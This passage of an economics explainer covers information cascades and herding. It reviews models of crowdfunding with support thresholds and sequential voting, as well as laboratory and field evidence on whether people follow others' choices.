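In the classic model, a seller can set only the price. Welch showed that the seller may set it low to avoid a down cascade. In the model with a threshold, the person raising the money, whom Cong and Xiao call the proposer, sets both the price and the threshold before anyone acts. The proposer knows no more than the supporters about whether the project is good and wants to earn as much as possible on average.

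The proposer needs to consider only certain prices. With a signal accuracy of 0.7, people behave the same way at every price above 0.5 and up to 0.7, so the proposer should charge 0.7 within that range. The next prices to consider are 0.845, 0.927 and 0.967, which are the beliefs justified by net counts of 2, 3 and 4 good signals.

If the price corresponds to a net count of k, the best threshold is

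$$T = \frac{N+k}{2},$$

rounded down if necessary. Suppose that 40 people will consider the project and the price is 0.967, so that k is 4 and the best threshold is 22. If 22 people support the project and 18 reject it, the net count is exactly 4, which is just enough to justify the price. If the twenty-second supporter arrives earlier, fewer people have rejected it and the evidence is stronger. The gatekeeper can therefore always support with an H, and no down cascade starts.

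If the threshold were lower, the project might be one supporter short while the net count was still far too low. The gatekeeper would then reject the project regardless of her signal, and so would everyone after her. If the threshold were higher, the project would sometimes fail even though the evidence justified the price.

Rounding creates one exception. If N + k is odd, the last person in line may reject regardless of her signal. This happens only when the N signals combined would not have justified the price, so it never stops a project that should have gone ahead.

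An up cascade always pushes support past this threshold. If 15 of the first 25 people support the project and 10 reject it, the net count is 5 and an up cascade starts. The remaining 15 people all support it, which makes 30 supporters.

Larger crowds call for higher prices. If signals have an accuracy of 0.7 and production is free, the proposer's best choices are as follows:

| People in the crowd | Best price | Best threshold | Probability that a good project goes ahead | Probability that a bad project goes ahead | Average revenue per person |
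|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.700 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.986 | 52 | above 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.474 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 504 | practically 1 | 0.0005 | 0.496 |

Without a threshold, the proposer could earn at most 0.316 per person from a very long line at this accuracy, by charging 0.5. When signals are weak, a threshold adds less revenue, because a small discount is enough to sell to everyone without one, but it still changes the price a great deal. In a simulation by Cong and Xiao with 2,000 people and an accuracy of 0.55, the best price is about 0.93 with a threshold and 0.45 without one. At 0.45, everyone buys whether or not the project is good.

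Each step up in price loses the proposer some supporters, because an up cascade needs more evidence to start and people who draw an L before then reject. At an accuracy of 0.7, each step loses a successful project about 0.75 supporters on average, and this number is practically the same in any large crowd. The higher price applies to every remaining supporter, so losing a few early ones for a slightly higher price is worth it with 1,000 people but often isn't with ten.

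A threshold can also get projects funded that are expensive to produce. With signals that are right 70 percent of the time, a unit cost of 0.8 would rule out any sale in the classic model. Suppose instead that three people consider the project, the price is 0.82 and two of them must support it. Ann can support it with an H because she will pay only if Bob also has one, in which case the project is worth 0.845. A good project then goes ahead with probability 0.49 and a bad one with probability 0.09. No threshold can get a project funded if its unit cost is higher than the belief that N H signals would justify.

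#### When people can give different amounts

Crowdfunding goals are usually sums of money, and people can often choose how much to give. Cong and Xiao describe a campaign with a goal of 10.1. Rich people can give 1 or 0.3, but poorer people can afford only 0.3. The campaign has raised 9, but the net count is three below the break-even count. The next person is rich and has an H.

If she gives 1, the total rises to 10 and any further contribution will complete the campaign. The net count is still two below break-even, so another H would not justify the price. The next person therefore rejects whatever his signal, which starts a down cascade. If she gives only 0.3, the total rises to 9.3, which leaves room for three more contributions of 0.3. If the next three people are poor and all have an H, the campaign reaches 10.2 with a net count one above break-even. She may therefore give less than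 she can afford so that others can reveal their signals. Cong and Xiao call this "prolonged learning".

### Why do mistakes disappear in a large crowd?

In the classic model, a crowd of a million is as likely to end up in a wrong cascade as a crowd of a thousand, because the first few people's choices determine what everyone else chooses.

With a suitable threshold, early rejections no longer stop later people from following their own signals, so later people can still affect the outcome. If a project is good and signals have an accuracy of 0.7, each person who follows her own signal raises the net count by an average of 0.4. In a large enough crowd, the count is therefore practically certain to reach the point at which an up cascade starts. Cong and Xiao prove in their 2021 draft that this holds at any fixed price of at least 1/2, as long as the threshold grows in proportion to the crowd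 and never exceeds (N + k)/2. The probability of missing a good project then approaches zero.

At a fixed price, though, a larger crowd does not get rid of the opposite mistake. The first few people may happen to draw H signals for a bad project and start an up cascade. In a very large crowd, the probability of this is

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k+1}.$$

At a price of 0.7, k is 1 and the probability is 0.18, the same as for a crowd of ten. If the price never changed, a crowd of a million would fund the same share of bad projects.

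Bad projects stop being funded only because the proposer raises the price as the crowd grows. A project goes ahead only when the evidence makes it worth its price, so at a price of 0.986, at least 98.6 percent of the projects that go ahead must be good. Good and bad projects are equally common to begin with, so a bad one goes ahead with a probability of at most 0.014/0.986, or about 1.4 percent. Cong and Xiao prove that the best price approaches 1 as the crowd grows without limit, so the probability of funding a bad project approaches zero.

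The proof then uses the proposer's revenue to show that good projects still get funded at these rising prices. In a large enough crowd, a proposer could earn almost the full value of all good projects by choosing a high fixed price with a suitable threshold. The best combination of price and threshold must earn at least as much, which would be impossible if a noticeable share of good projects failed.

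When the proposer charges as much as possible, only good projects get funded, even though the proposer doesn't seek that outcome for its own sake. The high price also leaves supporters with almost nothing. In the crowd of 100, they gain about 0.004 per person on average, while the proposer receives 0.474. Cong and Xiao find that supporters keep more if they can choose between larger and smaller contributions. When the price is too close to a project's value, rich supporters switch to the smaller amount, so the proposer can't take the full gain even in the largest crowds.

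The crowd's choices also reveal more than they would in the classic model. If a project fails at the best threshold, no up cascade has started, so nearly every choice has revealed a signal. Suppose 100 people consider a project that needs 52 supporters. If it gets 50, the net count is 0 and the project is as likely to be good as bad. If it gets 45, the net count is −10 and the project is almost certainly bad. A proposer can therefore learn from how narrowly a campaign failed. Once an up cascade has started, further supporters add no evidence, but in a large crowd the price is so high that a cascade starts only when people are already almost certain the project is good.

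Even when the right projects are funded, some people who should invest don't, because those who draw an L before an up cascade starts reject the project for good. Cong and Xiao also consider letting people wait. In one equilibrium, those with an H support immediately and those with an L wait until the end, so waiting reveals an L just as rejecting did. Once the last signal is in, those who waited can join if the project turns out to be worth its price. In the three-person example, this would raise the total expected gain from 0.255 to the full 0.276. In the large-crowd limit, everyone supports the good projects and nobody supports the bad ones.

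### What do these results assume about ties?

With a threshold of two or more supporters, people are often indifferent for a reason that does not exist in the classic model. If nobody else will support a project, one person's support changes nothing, so she may as well reject it. Everybody rejecting is therefore an equilibrium, however good the signals are. Cong and Xiao rule out this equilibrium by assuming that indifferent people support a project as long as it could still reach its threshold if everyone left in line supported it. They justify the assumption by noting that the proposer could offer a tiny bonus, payable only if the project goes ahead.

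This convention matters beyond rare coincidences. In the crowd of 1,000 with a threshold of 2, the fourth person supported only because of the convention, since her support was worth exactly zero when the fifth was certain to reject whatever his signal. Bob's support in the three-person example does not depend on it in the same way, because he expects to gain 0.05 if Carol follows her own signal.

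A second convention is that once a project can no longer reach its threshold, people with an H support it and people with an L reject it, although neither choice affects anyone's payoff. Without this convention, the same projects would go ahead, but the number of supporters of a failed project would be less informative about its quality.

Cong and Xiao also focus on what they call the "informer equilibrium", in which each person's action reveals her signal until a cascade starts. They prove that for any given price and threshold, exactly one such equilibrium exists. In some other equilibria, some people support the project whatever their signals, and later people ignore those actions.

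The convention about ties matters less if supporting a project costs something even when it fails, such as lost interest on the pledged money. In the 2021 draft, Cong and Xiao show that the pattern holds if this cost is small enough not to use up the gain that people with an H expect. In the three-person example, Bob expects to gain only 0.05 from supporting after Ann has rejected. If pledging cost him more than that whether or not the project went ahead, he would reject even with an H, and Ann's rejection would again end all support.

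## Does requiring several approvals always prevent herding?

A support threshold prevents a cascade of rejections only if people expect those after them to keep using their own signals. In the earlier three-person example, with a signal accuracy of 0.7, a cost of 0.6 and a threshold of two, Bob supports after an H signal, even though Ann rejected, because he expects Carol to use her signal too.

Suppose instead that everyone expects Bob and Carol to reject after Ann does, as they would without a threshold, and that Carol would treat any support from Bob as a mistake. Even if Carol has an H, it only cancels Ann's L, so she rejects. Bob's support would therefore change nothing, so he may as well reject too. Nobody can gain by acting differently, so this is also an equilibrium, with the same down cascade as the classic model.

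Everyone may reject an expensive project from the start, even though expensive projects are the ones a threshold was supposed to help. At a price of 0.82, two H signals justify supporting but one does not. If Bob wouldn't treat Ann's support as evidence, his own H signal would give him only a 0.7 probability that the project is good, and he would reject. Ann therefore has no reason to support, whatever her signal.

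### Can people be relied on to choose the better equilibrium?

Cong and Xiao exclude these outcomes with their rule that indifferent people support a viable project, which they justify by the possibility of a tiny bonus if it goes ahead. But such a bonus is worth nothing to someone who is sure the project will fail. A tiny payment that supporters kept even if the project failed would not solve the problem either, because people would take it whatever their signals, and others would still learn nothing from their support.

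Their second reply is *payoff dominance*, the principle that people will not settle on an equilibrium if another one makes some of them better off and nobody worse off. The down cascade after Ann's rejection fails this test because it leaves Bob and Carol each about 0.01 worse off on average and Ann no better off. Cong and Xiao suggest that people could agree on the better equilibrium by talking before they receive their signals. Committee members might do that, but strangers who visit a crowdfunding page over several weeks probably can't.

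Thresholds can also cause the opposite failure, in which people approve without using their signals because somebody else will decide. Suppose the cost is 0.5 and all three people must support the project. Ann and Bob support it whatever their signals, and Carol supports it only with an H. If Ann has an L, she expects to break even, because a project that goes ahead is then as likely to be good as bad. The decision depends only on Carol's signal, so a good project goes ahead with probability 0.7, compared with 0.784 if the three had pooled their signals and followed the majority.

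Cong and Xiao call people like Ann and Bob "free riders". No cascade has begun, because someone later in the line can still reveal a signal.

Contrary to what Cong and Xiao say, payoff dominance does not rule out this example, because everyone expects to gain 0.1 both here and in the informer equilibrium with the same cost and threshold. In the informer equilibrium, Ann follows her own signal, and if she supports the project, the others join her whatever they know. The decision then depends on Ann's signal instead of Carol's, so in both equilibria the group is no better informed than one person.

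Cong and Xiao's third reply is that someone with an L would rather wait, if she can, than approve blindly. But they note that backers often can't or don't wait, since following a campaign takes attention and the shares may run out. Waiting also creates new coordination problems, so people might not find the good equilibrium that exists when they can wait.

Their replies are most convincing for very large crowds. They prove that if the proposer chooses the best price and threshold, the earlier result for large crowds holds in every equilibrium that payoff dominance does not rule out. This offers little reassurance about small groups whose threshold someone else has set.

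### Who pays for the evidence?

People in these models receive their signals for free. If finding evidence takes money or effort, an approval threshold can give them a reason to look for it or to leave the search to others.

Terovitis (2019), in *Raising capital under demand uncertainty*, considers an entrepreneur who needs 0.5 for a project that will be worth 1 if demand is high and nothing if it is low. The initial chance of high demand is 30 percent. Each investor can pay 0.01 for a check, which always gives a good result if demand is high and does so half the time if demand is low. One good result raises the chance of high demand to 46 percent, two raise it to 63 percent and three to 77 percent. A single bad result proves the project is worthless.

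A lone investor would not pay to check the project, because even a good result would leave it worth less than it costs. But if the project needs two backers, who choose in turn, the first has a reason to check because she will pay for the project only if the second also backs it. Seeing her back it gives the second a reason to check too, because one more good result would then make the project worthwhile.

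The first investor is more likely than the second to pay for a check on a project that doesn't go ahead. The project has a 47.5 percent chance of going ahead before the first investor checks it, and a 73 percent chance by the time the second investor does. In the contract that Terovitis recommends, the entrepreneur compensates the first investor with more of the profit by letting her contribute 0.30 of the total, while the second contributes only 0.20.

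Terovitis argues that the target must equal the number of good results needed to make the project worth its cost, which is two in this example. With a target of one, the project could go ahead on a single good result and would then lose money on average. With a target of three, each investor might skip the check and rely on the other two, because two good results already make the project worth 0.13 more than it costs.

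However, the argument against a higher target fails for these numbers. After two good results, a third investor still has an 18 percent chance of discovering that the project is worthless. If she is putting in a third of the money, the check saves her 0.031 on average, about three times what it costs. She would skip it only if her stake were below about 0.054. Free riding is therefore a greater danger in large crowds, where each person has little money at risk compared with the cost of investigating.

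*Financing Efficiency of Securities-Based Crowdfunding* (Brown and Davies, 2020) studies investors who decide at the same time. As Cong and Xiao describe the model, the entrepreneur sets the threshold only after seeing the total contributions, and the rule creates a "losers' blessing" that discourages investors from acquiring information.

The earlier example of three people who pledge simultaneously shows how a group can approve a project that nobody has checked. In that example, even a person with an L signal gains by pledging, because the others will probably stop a bad project. But if she would pledge with either signal, she has no reason to pay for one, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody checks. This problem doesn't arise in Cong and Xiao's model, because signals are free, people choose in turn and the proposer commits to a threshold in advance.

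### Why is voting different from funding?

Someone who declines to fund a project neither pays nor gains if it goes ahead. A voter, however, has to live with any proposal that passes, so she cares about the group's decision even when she is on the losing side.

Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, start from the fact that a vote matters only when it decides the outcome. Suppose five committee members vote in turn on a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad, and three yes votes will pass it. Passing a bad proposal is as harmful as rejecting a good one, and each member's signal is right with probability 0.7. Ann and Bob have voted yes, and Carol has an L signal.

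If Carol were investing her own money at a cost of 1/2, she would follow the first two. As a voter, she can reason that her vote matters only if Dan and Eve both vote no. In that case, if everyone votes according to their own signal, the other four members have two H signals and two L signals between them. Her own L should then decide the matter, so she votes no.

Carol would reach the same conclusion in a secret ballot, where her vote would matter only if the others split two to two. By watching the earlier votes, she learns who voted which way, but this doesn't help her when everyone's signal is equally good. Dekel and Piccione prove that if voters are alike in this sense and there are two options, any symmetric equilibrium in which people use their signals in a secret ballot is also an equilibrium when they vote in turn.

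### Why can voters still herd?

The same committee has another equilibrium, in which everyone follows a lead of two votes. Once Ann and Bob have voted yes, Dan and Eve will vote yes regardless of their signals or what Carol does. Carol's vote can't change the result, so she has no reason to vote no. Dekel and Piccione credit Fey and Wit with independently showing that both kinds of behaviour are equilibria of the same game.

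The two equilibria differ in what voters expect later voters to do. With five voters, the committee is about equally likely to be right in both equilibria, with probability 0.837 if everyone votes according to their own signal and 0.819 if they follow a two-vote lead. With 101 voters, the probability is above 0.9999 if everyone votes according to their own signal and about 0.845 if they follow a two-vote lead.

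Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with collective preferences*, prove that herding is an equilibrium in a much wider class of situations where people care about one another's choices. Their two main assumptions are that nobody is ever worse off because another person chose the right action, and that everyone agrees on how likely it must be that the option is good before it is worth adopting. In this equilibrium, people act as though they cared only about their own choice.

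Suppose Ann has voted yes and Bob has an H. If Bob votes yes, a herd begins. Being public-spirited, he might vote no to keep the others using their signals, but they will count his vote as an L. If they later herd on no with a lead of two, the true evidence will be evenly balanced, because Bob's supposed L was an H. His no vote can therefore cause a rejection only when the evidence does not favour one.

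Cong and Xiao's funding game also satisfies both assumptions, with the cost C as the shared standard for supporting. Ali and Kartik's result therefore covers the down cascade that follows Ann's rejection, even when the project has a threshold. That cascade does not contradict Cong and Xiao's theorem, which applies only to equilibria where indifferent people support the project.

Voters who care only about the result are indifferent about how they vote once a herd has made their votes irrelevant. Ali and Kartik point out that even a slight desire to have voted for the right side gives them a reason to follow the herd. This desire could matter a lot in a large election, where one vote is very unlikely to be decisive. Ali and Kartik know of no general account of which other equilibria exist when voters have both motives.

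A long run of identical votes does not by itself show harmful herding. Once one side has won, the remaining voters may all vote with the winners without affecting the result. Dekel and Piccione therefore doubt that cascades explain why US states coordinate their primary dates, though they concede that their model covers only two candidates and doesn't apply directly to primaries. Ali and Kartik are more sympathetic to the idea that early primary voters have too much influence.

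#### When everyone must agree

The order of voting matters even less under a unanimity rule. A yes vote can be decisive only if everyone else also votes yes. In a secret ballot, each voter has to assume that the others vote yes, while in a sequential vote, each voter can see that everyone before her has done so. Dekel and Piccione show that essentially the same equilibria exist whatever the order, even if voters differ in their preferences or the quality of their information.

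This does not make unanimity a good way to combine evidence. As with three simultaneous pledges, a member with an L should vote yes if the other two vote according to their signals. In *Information Aggregation and Equilibrium Selection in Committees*, Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2007) calculate the best equilibrium for committees of three and six that must be unanimous to convict a defendant. In that equilibrium, two members vote according to their signals and the rest always vote to convict. With a signal accuracy of 0.7, the committee convicts 49 percent of guilty defendants and acquits 91 percent of innocent ones. If guilt and innocence are equally likely, it is right 70 percent of the time, the same as one member deciding alone.

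#### When voting in turn helps

Seeing earlier votes can improve the decision if voters share an unusual code. In an example from Dekel and Piccione, a proposal needs two of three votes but is worth passing only if all three members have an H. The first member votes no with an H and yes with an L. If she votes yes, the others both vote no. If she votes no, they follow their own signals. The proposal then passes exactly when it should, which no strategies in a secret ballot could achieve. A committee would find it hard to arrive at such a code without discussing it, and members who can discuss it could share their signals instead.

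The order of voting can also matter when members differ in expertise. Dekel and Piccione find that better-informed members should vote earlier when there are two possible signals and everyone shares a goal. The Sanhedrin did the opposite, which helps when each person follows others for her own benefit. Dekel and Piccione add that it is easy to construct examples where the best-informed person should not go first.

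### What if voters want to be on the winning side?

Voters may also herd when there is no right answer to learn. Alon, Babaioff and colleagues, in *Sequential Voting with Externalities*, model people who vote publicly on a social network. Each person prefers one of two alternatives and wants it to win, but also dislikes having voted against the winner. People are evenly split between the alternatives, and voting ends when one alternative leads by M votes.

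Suppose an alternative wins once it leads by M votes, and a voter's payoff is 10 if she votes for her favourite and it wins, 3 if she votes for the other alternative and that wins, and 1 if she votes for the loser. If the other alternative leads by M − 1 and M is large, her favourite has only a slim chance even if she votes for it, so she is better off voting for the likely winner. A lead of M − 1 therefore guarantees victory, which puts a voter who faces a lead of M − 2 in much the same position. The same reasoning applies to each smaller lead down to four, so everyone votes for an alternative once it leads by four.

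With these payoffs, people begin to herd at a lead of four, whether M is 10 or 10,000. Alon and colleagues prove that this lead depends only on the payoffs, so requiring a larger margin of victory does not bring more people's preferences into the decision.

Alon and colleagues show that letting people vote in turn, with earlier votes visible, can make the majority's true favourite more likely to win than a secret ballot would. If slightly more people are expected to prefer one alternative, voters in a secret ballot may all choose it just to be on the winning side. When they vote in turn, at least the first person may vote sincerely. However, the payoffs for which voting in turn does better become very rare as the number of voters grows.

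### What do people do in experiments?

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, tested how group rewards affect herding. Participants acted in a random order. Each received a private signal about which of two states had been drawn and then announced a decision that everyone could hear. The experiment compared three ways of paying them:

| Basis for payment | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a person's own decision was right | Cascades formed, as in an earlier experiment |
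| Whether the majority's decision was right | Cascades became much less common |
| Mostly whether a person agreed with the majority | Substantial cascades formed |

Theory allows voters either to herd or to follow their own signals under majority rule, so Hung and Plott's result is evidence about which they tend to do. Participants relied more on their own signals when the group's decision determined their pay. They may have worked out when their votes would be decisive, but they may also have found it easier to announce what they saw because their own answer no longer determined their pay.

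Ali and colleagues compared secret ballots with voting in turn under a unanimity rule. Their data cover 222 participants in committees of three or six, some with fixed membership and others with new members each round. Each person's signal was right with probability 0.67 or 0.70. People whose signal pointed to innocence voted to convict between 35 and 44 percent of the time in committees of three, and between 48 and 62 percent of the time in committees of six. Theory predicts a larger increase, from about 31 to 65 percent.

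The six-person committees reached these decisions:

| Voting procedure | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot, new members each round | 27% | 97% |
| Secret ballot, fixed membership | 27% | 99% |
| Voting in turn, new members each round | 38% | 87% |
| Voting in turn, fixed membership | 33% | 87% |

When people voted in turn, they convicted more of the guilty and more of the innocent. Ali and colleagues suggest that later members with innocent signals may have copied earlier votes to convict. The evidence is tentative, because the sessions took place in different years, with different participants and software, and Ali and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

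Voting in turn did not improve the committees' overall judgement. With guilty and innocent defendants weighted equally, all four kinds of six-person committee were right between 60 and 63 percent of the time, less often than one member following her own signal would have been. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports paired tests of both procedures under unanimity and majority rule, and also finds that behaviour generally does not match the theoretical predictions.

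### Do backers and lenders follow one another?

Field data show that people respond to earlier support when a project needs many backers. Terovitis cites work by Åstebro, Fernández Sierra and colleagues (2017) as evidence of rational herding in equity crowdfunding, where backers receive shares in a company. In their data from a European platform, a large recent pledge made further pledges larger and more likely, while a long gap since the last pledge had the opposite effect. This fits Herrera and Hörner's model, in which a long gap suggests unseen refusals.

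Zhang and Liu (2012), in *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets*, studied Prosper, an American website where individuals could jointly fund a loan. A loan went ahead only if it was fully funded. Loan requests that had already attracted more money tended to attract still more, even after Zhang and Liu controlled for lasting differences between requests and for the direct benefits of joining a well-funded one.

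They also found that this momentum was stronger for borrowers with poor credit grades and weaker for borrowers whose friends had endorsed them. Lenders who merely copied others would have no reason to treat these borrowers differently, but rational lenders would, because people who support a borrower with an obvious weakness probably know something good about her, whereas an endorsement already explains some of the support.

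Such momentum fits Cong and Xiao's prediction that support can cascade before a project reaches its threshold, but it does not show that thresholds prevent cascades of rejection. To test whether they do, researchers would need to know who looked at a failing campaign, what private evidence they had, and whether they would have acted differently without the threshold.

Cong and Xiao cite a 2017 study by Xu of crowdfunding campaigns that reached their goals. In that study, a 50 percent increase in the amount pledged was associated with only a 9 percent increase in the probability that the product later reached the market outside the platform. Cong and Xiao read this weak relationship as consistent with an up cascade, in which extra backers add little information. But a product's later success also depends on things that backers can't judge, such as how well its makers run a business, so the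 relationship might be weak even if every backer had used her own signal.

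## Do people herd as the model predicts?

Records of everyday choices rarely show what people privately knew, so most tests of the model are laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter gives participants their private signals.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran the first of these tests. They used the urn game from the earlier classroom example, with a signal accuracy of 2/3. Six participants, in random order, each drew a ball in private and announced which urn they thought it came from. Everyone who guessed correctly earned money.

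When the first few guesses favored one urn strongly enough to outweigh a contrary draw, later participants usually followed them. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they were possible. Some cascades settled on the wrong urn, as the model predicts.

Participants did not always follow a cascade when the model predicts they would. A later analysis of the data found that people whose draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than 25 percent of the time. People whose draw agreed with the cascade still went against it nearly 5 percent of the time, and no version of the model can explain those choices except as mistakes.

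### Were participants only counting?

In this design, a participant can make all the right choices without knowing Bayes' rule, by counting the earlier guesses for each urn, adding her own draw and picking the urn with the higher total. The results therefore could not show whether participants weighed the evidence or merely followed the majority.

Anderson and Holt answered this objection with a second design, in which one kind of ball was more informative than the other. Urn A held six *a* balls and one *b*, and urn B held five *a* balls and two *b*. An *a* is only 1.2 times as likely to come from urn A as from urn B, whereas a *b* is twice as likely to come from urn B as from urn A. One *b* therefore outweighs three *a* draws, which together favour urn A by a factor of only 1.73 (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2). Someone who can infer that two others drew *a*, and who has drawn *b* herself, should guess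 urn B, even though a simple count favours urn A.

Most choices in this design still agreed with Bayes' rule, although some participants went with the count when the two differed. Counting therefore can't fully explain what people did in the simpler game, but it probably explains part of it.

### Did people ignore their signals or only act alike?

In the urn game, a run of identical guesses may be a cascade or only a herd. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) presents a way to observe the difference directly.

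Eight participants each drew a number between −10 and 10. Action A was right if the eight numbers added up to more than zero, and action B was right otherwise. Before seeing her own number, each participant saw the earlier actions and named a cutoff. She then took action A if her number was above the cutoff and B if it was below. A cutoff of −10 would show that she was in a cascade, because she had committed to A whatever number she drew.

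A rational Ann sets her cutoff at 0. If she takes action A, her number lies between 0 and 10 and averages 5, so Bob should set his cutoff at −5. If he also takes A, his number lies between −5 and 10 and averages 2.5. The two averages add up to 7.5, so Carol's cutoff should be −7.5. If she takes A as well, the next cutoff is −8.75. The cutoffs approach −10 but never reach it, so the theory predicts herds without cascades.

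Runs of at least five identical actions formed in about a third of the rounds, and nearly all of them were on the right action. Some participants set their cutoffs at the limit, which a rational person would never do. But people generally gave earlier actions too little weight, especially when they were among the first to act. Çelen and Kariv tried to explain this with a model in which people allow for errors by those before them.

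### What happens in longer lines?

In the basic model, a cascade lasts forever. Six guesses are too few to test this, because a cascade that starts with the third person has only four chances to break. *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) repeated the urn game with lines of 20 and 40 students. Signals were correct with probability 5/9 or 6/9, and a correct guess paid $1.00 and a wrong one $0.10.

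They counted a cascade as starting once one guess led the other by two, leaving out guesses made during earlier cascades. This definition depends only on what people did, so it doesn't establish that anyone was ignoring a signal. The results were as follows:

| | Accuracy 5/9, 20 people | Accuracy 5/9, 40 people | Accuracy 6/9, 20 people | Accuracy 6/9, 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences played | 116 | 56 | 90 | 60 |
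| Sequences with a cascade that never broke | 5 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Average number of cascades per sequence | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Average length of a cascade | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| Length predicted by the basic model | 17.3 | 37.3 | 17.4 | 37.4 |

A cascade formed in all 322 sequences, but only 25 had one that lasted to the end. People therefore soon start to agree, as the model predicts, but their agreement usually breaks down, which the model does not predict. The predictions fit better when signals are stronger. In one extra session with a signal accuracy of 3/4, 28 of 30 sequences had unbroken cascades.

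People who broke cascades were mostly following their own signals, which contradicted the cascade in 84 percent of breaks. Later participants seem to have understood this, since about three quarters of the choices made immediately after a break agreed with the chooser's own signal. Breaking a cascade therefore revealed information that would have stayed hidden if everyone had conformed.

As a result, crowds' choices tended to improve. After a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6 percent of the time, while a broken wrong cascade was followed by a correct one more than 21 percent of the time. Most wrong cascades re-formed on the same wrong urn, so correction often took several attempts. But wrong cascades were also shorter. In lines of 40 with the more accurate signals, they lasted 5.5 choices on average, compared with 8.3 for correct ones.

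#### A model of people who make mistakes

Goeree and colleagues explain these patterns with *quantal response equilibrium*, a theory in which people sometimes choose the worse option, but less often when the mistake would cost them more. Everyone knows that others do this and allows for it. If b is a person's belief that urn A is the right one, she guesses A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(1-2b)}}.$$

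The number λ measures how reliably she picks the better option. When λ is zero, she guesses at random, and as λ grows without limit, she becomes perfectly rational. The estimate of λ from the whole experiment is about 6.1. At that value, a person who is 60 percent sure of urn A would guess A 77 percent of the time, and one who is 90 percent sure would guess A 99 percent of the time.

Under this rule, a signal always changes the probability of each guess at least slightly, so every action reveals some information and, strictly speaking, nobody is ever in a cascade. Goeree and colleagues prove that the social belief then converges to the truth. Occasional mistakes have the same effect here as very strong signals had in Smith and Sørensen's model, because no run is long enough to make everyone's choice certain in advance.

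Mistakes alone did not explain the data well enough. The rule implies that an indifferent person guesses at random, but indifferent participants followed their own signals 85 percent of the time. The model fit much better when Goeree and colleagues allowed for people overweighting their own signals. Their best estimate was that a person counted her own signal as about two and a half signals.

This can stop a cascade from starting. In the earlier urn example, Ann's and Bob's guesses put the odds at 4 to 1, and Carol's contrary draw only halved them, so she followed. If she counted her draw two and a half times, she would divide the odds by about 5.5 and lean slightly toward the other urn.

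### Do market professionals do better?

Students playing for small sums may not behave like people who interpret other people's choices for a living. In *Information Cascades* (2007), Alevy, Haigh and List compared traders from the Chicago Board of Trade with college students in the urn game. Across more than 1,500 decisions, the traders were better at judging how much information the earlier guesses contained. They joined slightly fewer cascades than the students did, and significantly fewer wrong ones.

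Students also behaved differently when the game was about avoiding losses instead of making gains, but the traders did not. Experience therefore seems to help people interpret others' actions, though Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the traders also sometimes followed others' incorrect actions against their own signals.

### How strong must the case for following be?

Individual experiments are small, and a participant who refuses to follow may have good reason to doubt those who chose before her. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments to find out when following others actually earned participants more. Its main regression covers 21,670 decisions.

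His method doesn't require any theory of what participants believed. It groups together everyone in one experiment who had seen the same earlier guesses and drawn the same signal. The experimenter knows which urn was right each time, so we can count how often people in that group would have won by going against their signal. If they would have won more than half the time, they should have gone against it. This count takes account of any mistakes that earlier participants tended to make.

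By this measure, participants who should have followed others failed to do so most of the time. An earlier version of Weizsäcker's paper reports that they earned 53 percent of the possible payoffs in such situations, only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, whereas a person with correct expectations would have done so at anything above even odds.

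The size of the bias doesn't depend much on which data go into the calculation. When the same position occurs only a few times, chance can make following look better or worse than it was. Regressions that correct for this kind of error, limited to positions that occurred more than 10, 30 or 100 times, put the turning point at a probability of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.66 respectively, or odds of between 1.9 and 2.4 to 1.

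People learned best from others when all the earlier guesses agreed. Weizsäcker's appendix shows that after a series of identical guesses, people early in the sequence mostly followed their own signals, while those later in the sequence were fairly quick to follow others. When the earlier guesses were mixed, people were much less likely to go against their own signals, even when doing so would have been the better choice.

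#### The reply

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, object to how he measures the value of following. The experimenters told participants how likely each urn was and how accurate the signals were, but Weizsäcker's calculation uses the frequencies that happened to occur. If urn A was the correct urn in 12 of 20 rounds by luck, his method treats it as the better bet, but participants could not have known this. In four of the experimental treatments, his method implies that the first person should have gone against her own signal, which can never be right.

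They simulated players who had correct beliefs but made random mistakes. When they applied Weizsäcker's measure to these players, the turning point appeared to be 0.56 or 0.66, depending on how often the players made mistakes, instead of the correct 0.5. Some of the apparent reluctance to follow could therefore come from the measure itself.

They then repeated the analysis with the true probabilities, using their own collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. About 95 percent of the material was the same as Weizsäcker's. The two sets of results compare as follows:

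| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being wrong at which people abandon their signal | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| The same figure as odds | about 2.1 to 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| Correct choices when people should follow others | 44% | 60% |

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that participants earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have brought them when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own signals. They describe people as moderately successful at learning from others. They also argue that, once the value of following is measured correctly, people do better after unanimous guesses simply because there is more to gain, not because such guesses are easy to interpret, as Weizsäcker had proposed.

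In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three researchers found hardly any bias toward people's own signals, so the bias may depend on how much practice people get. But even the corrected analysis rejects the hypothesis that people respond correctly to the evidence they see, and the published version of the comment (2013) upholds that finding.

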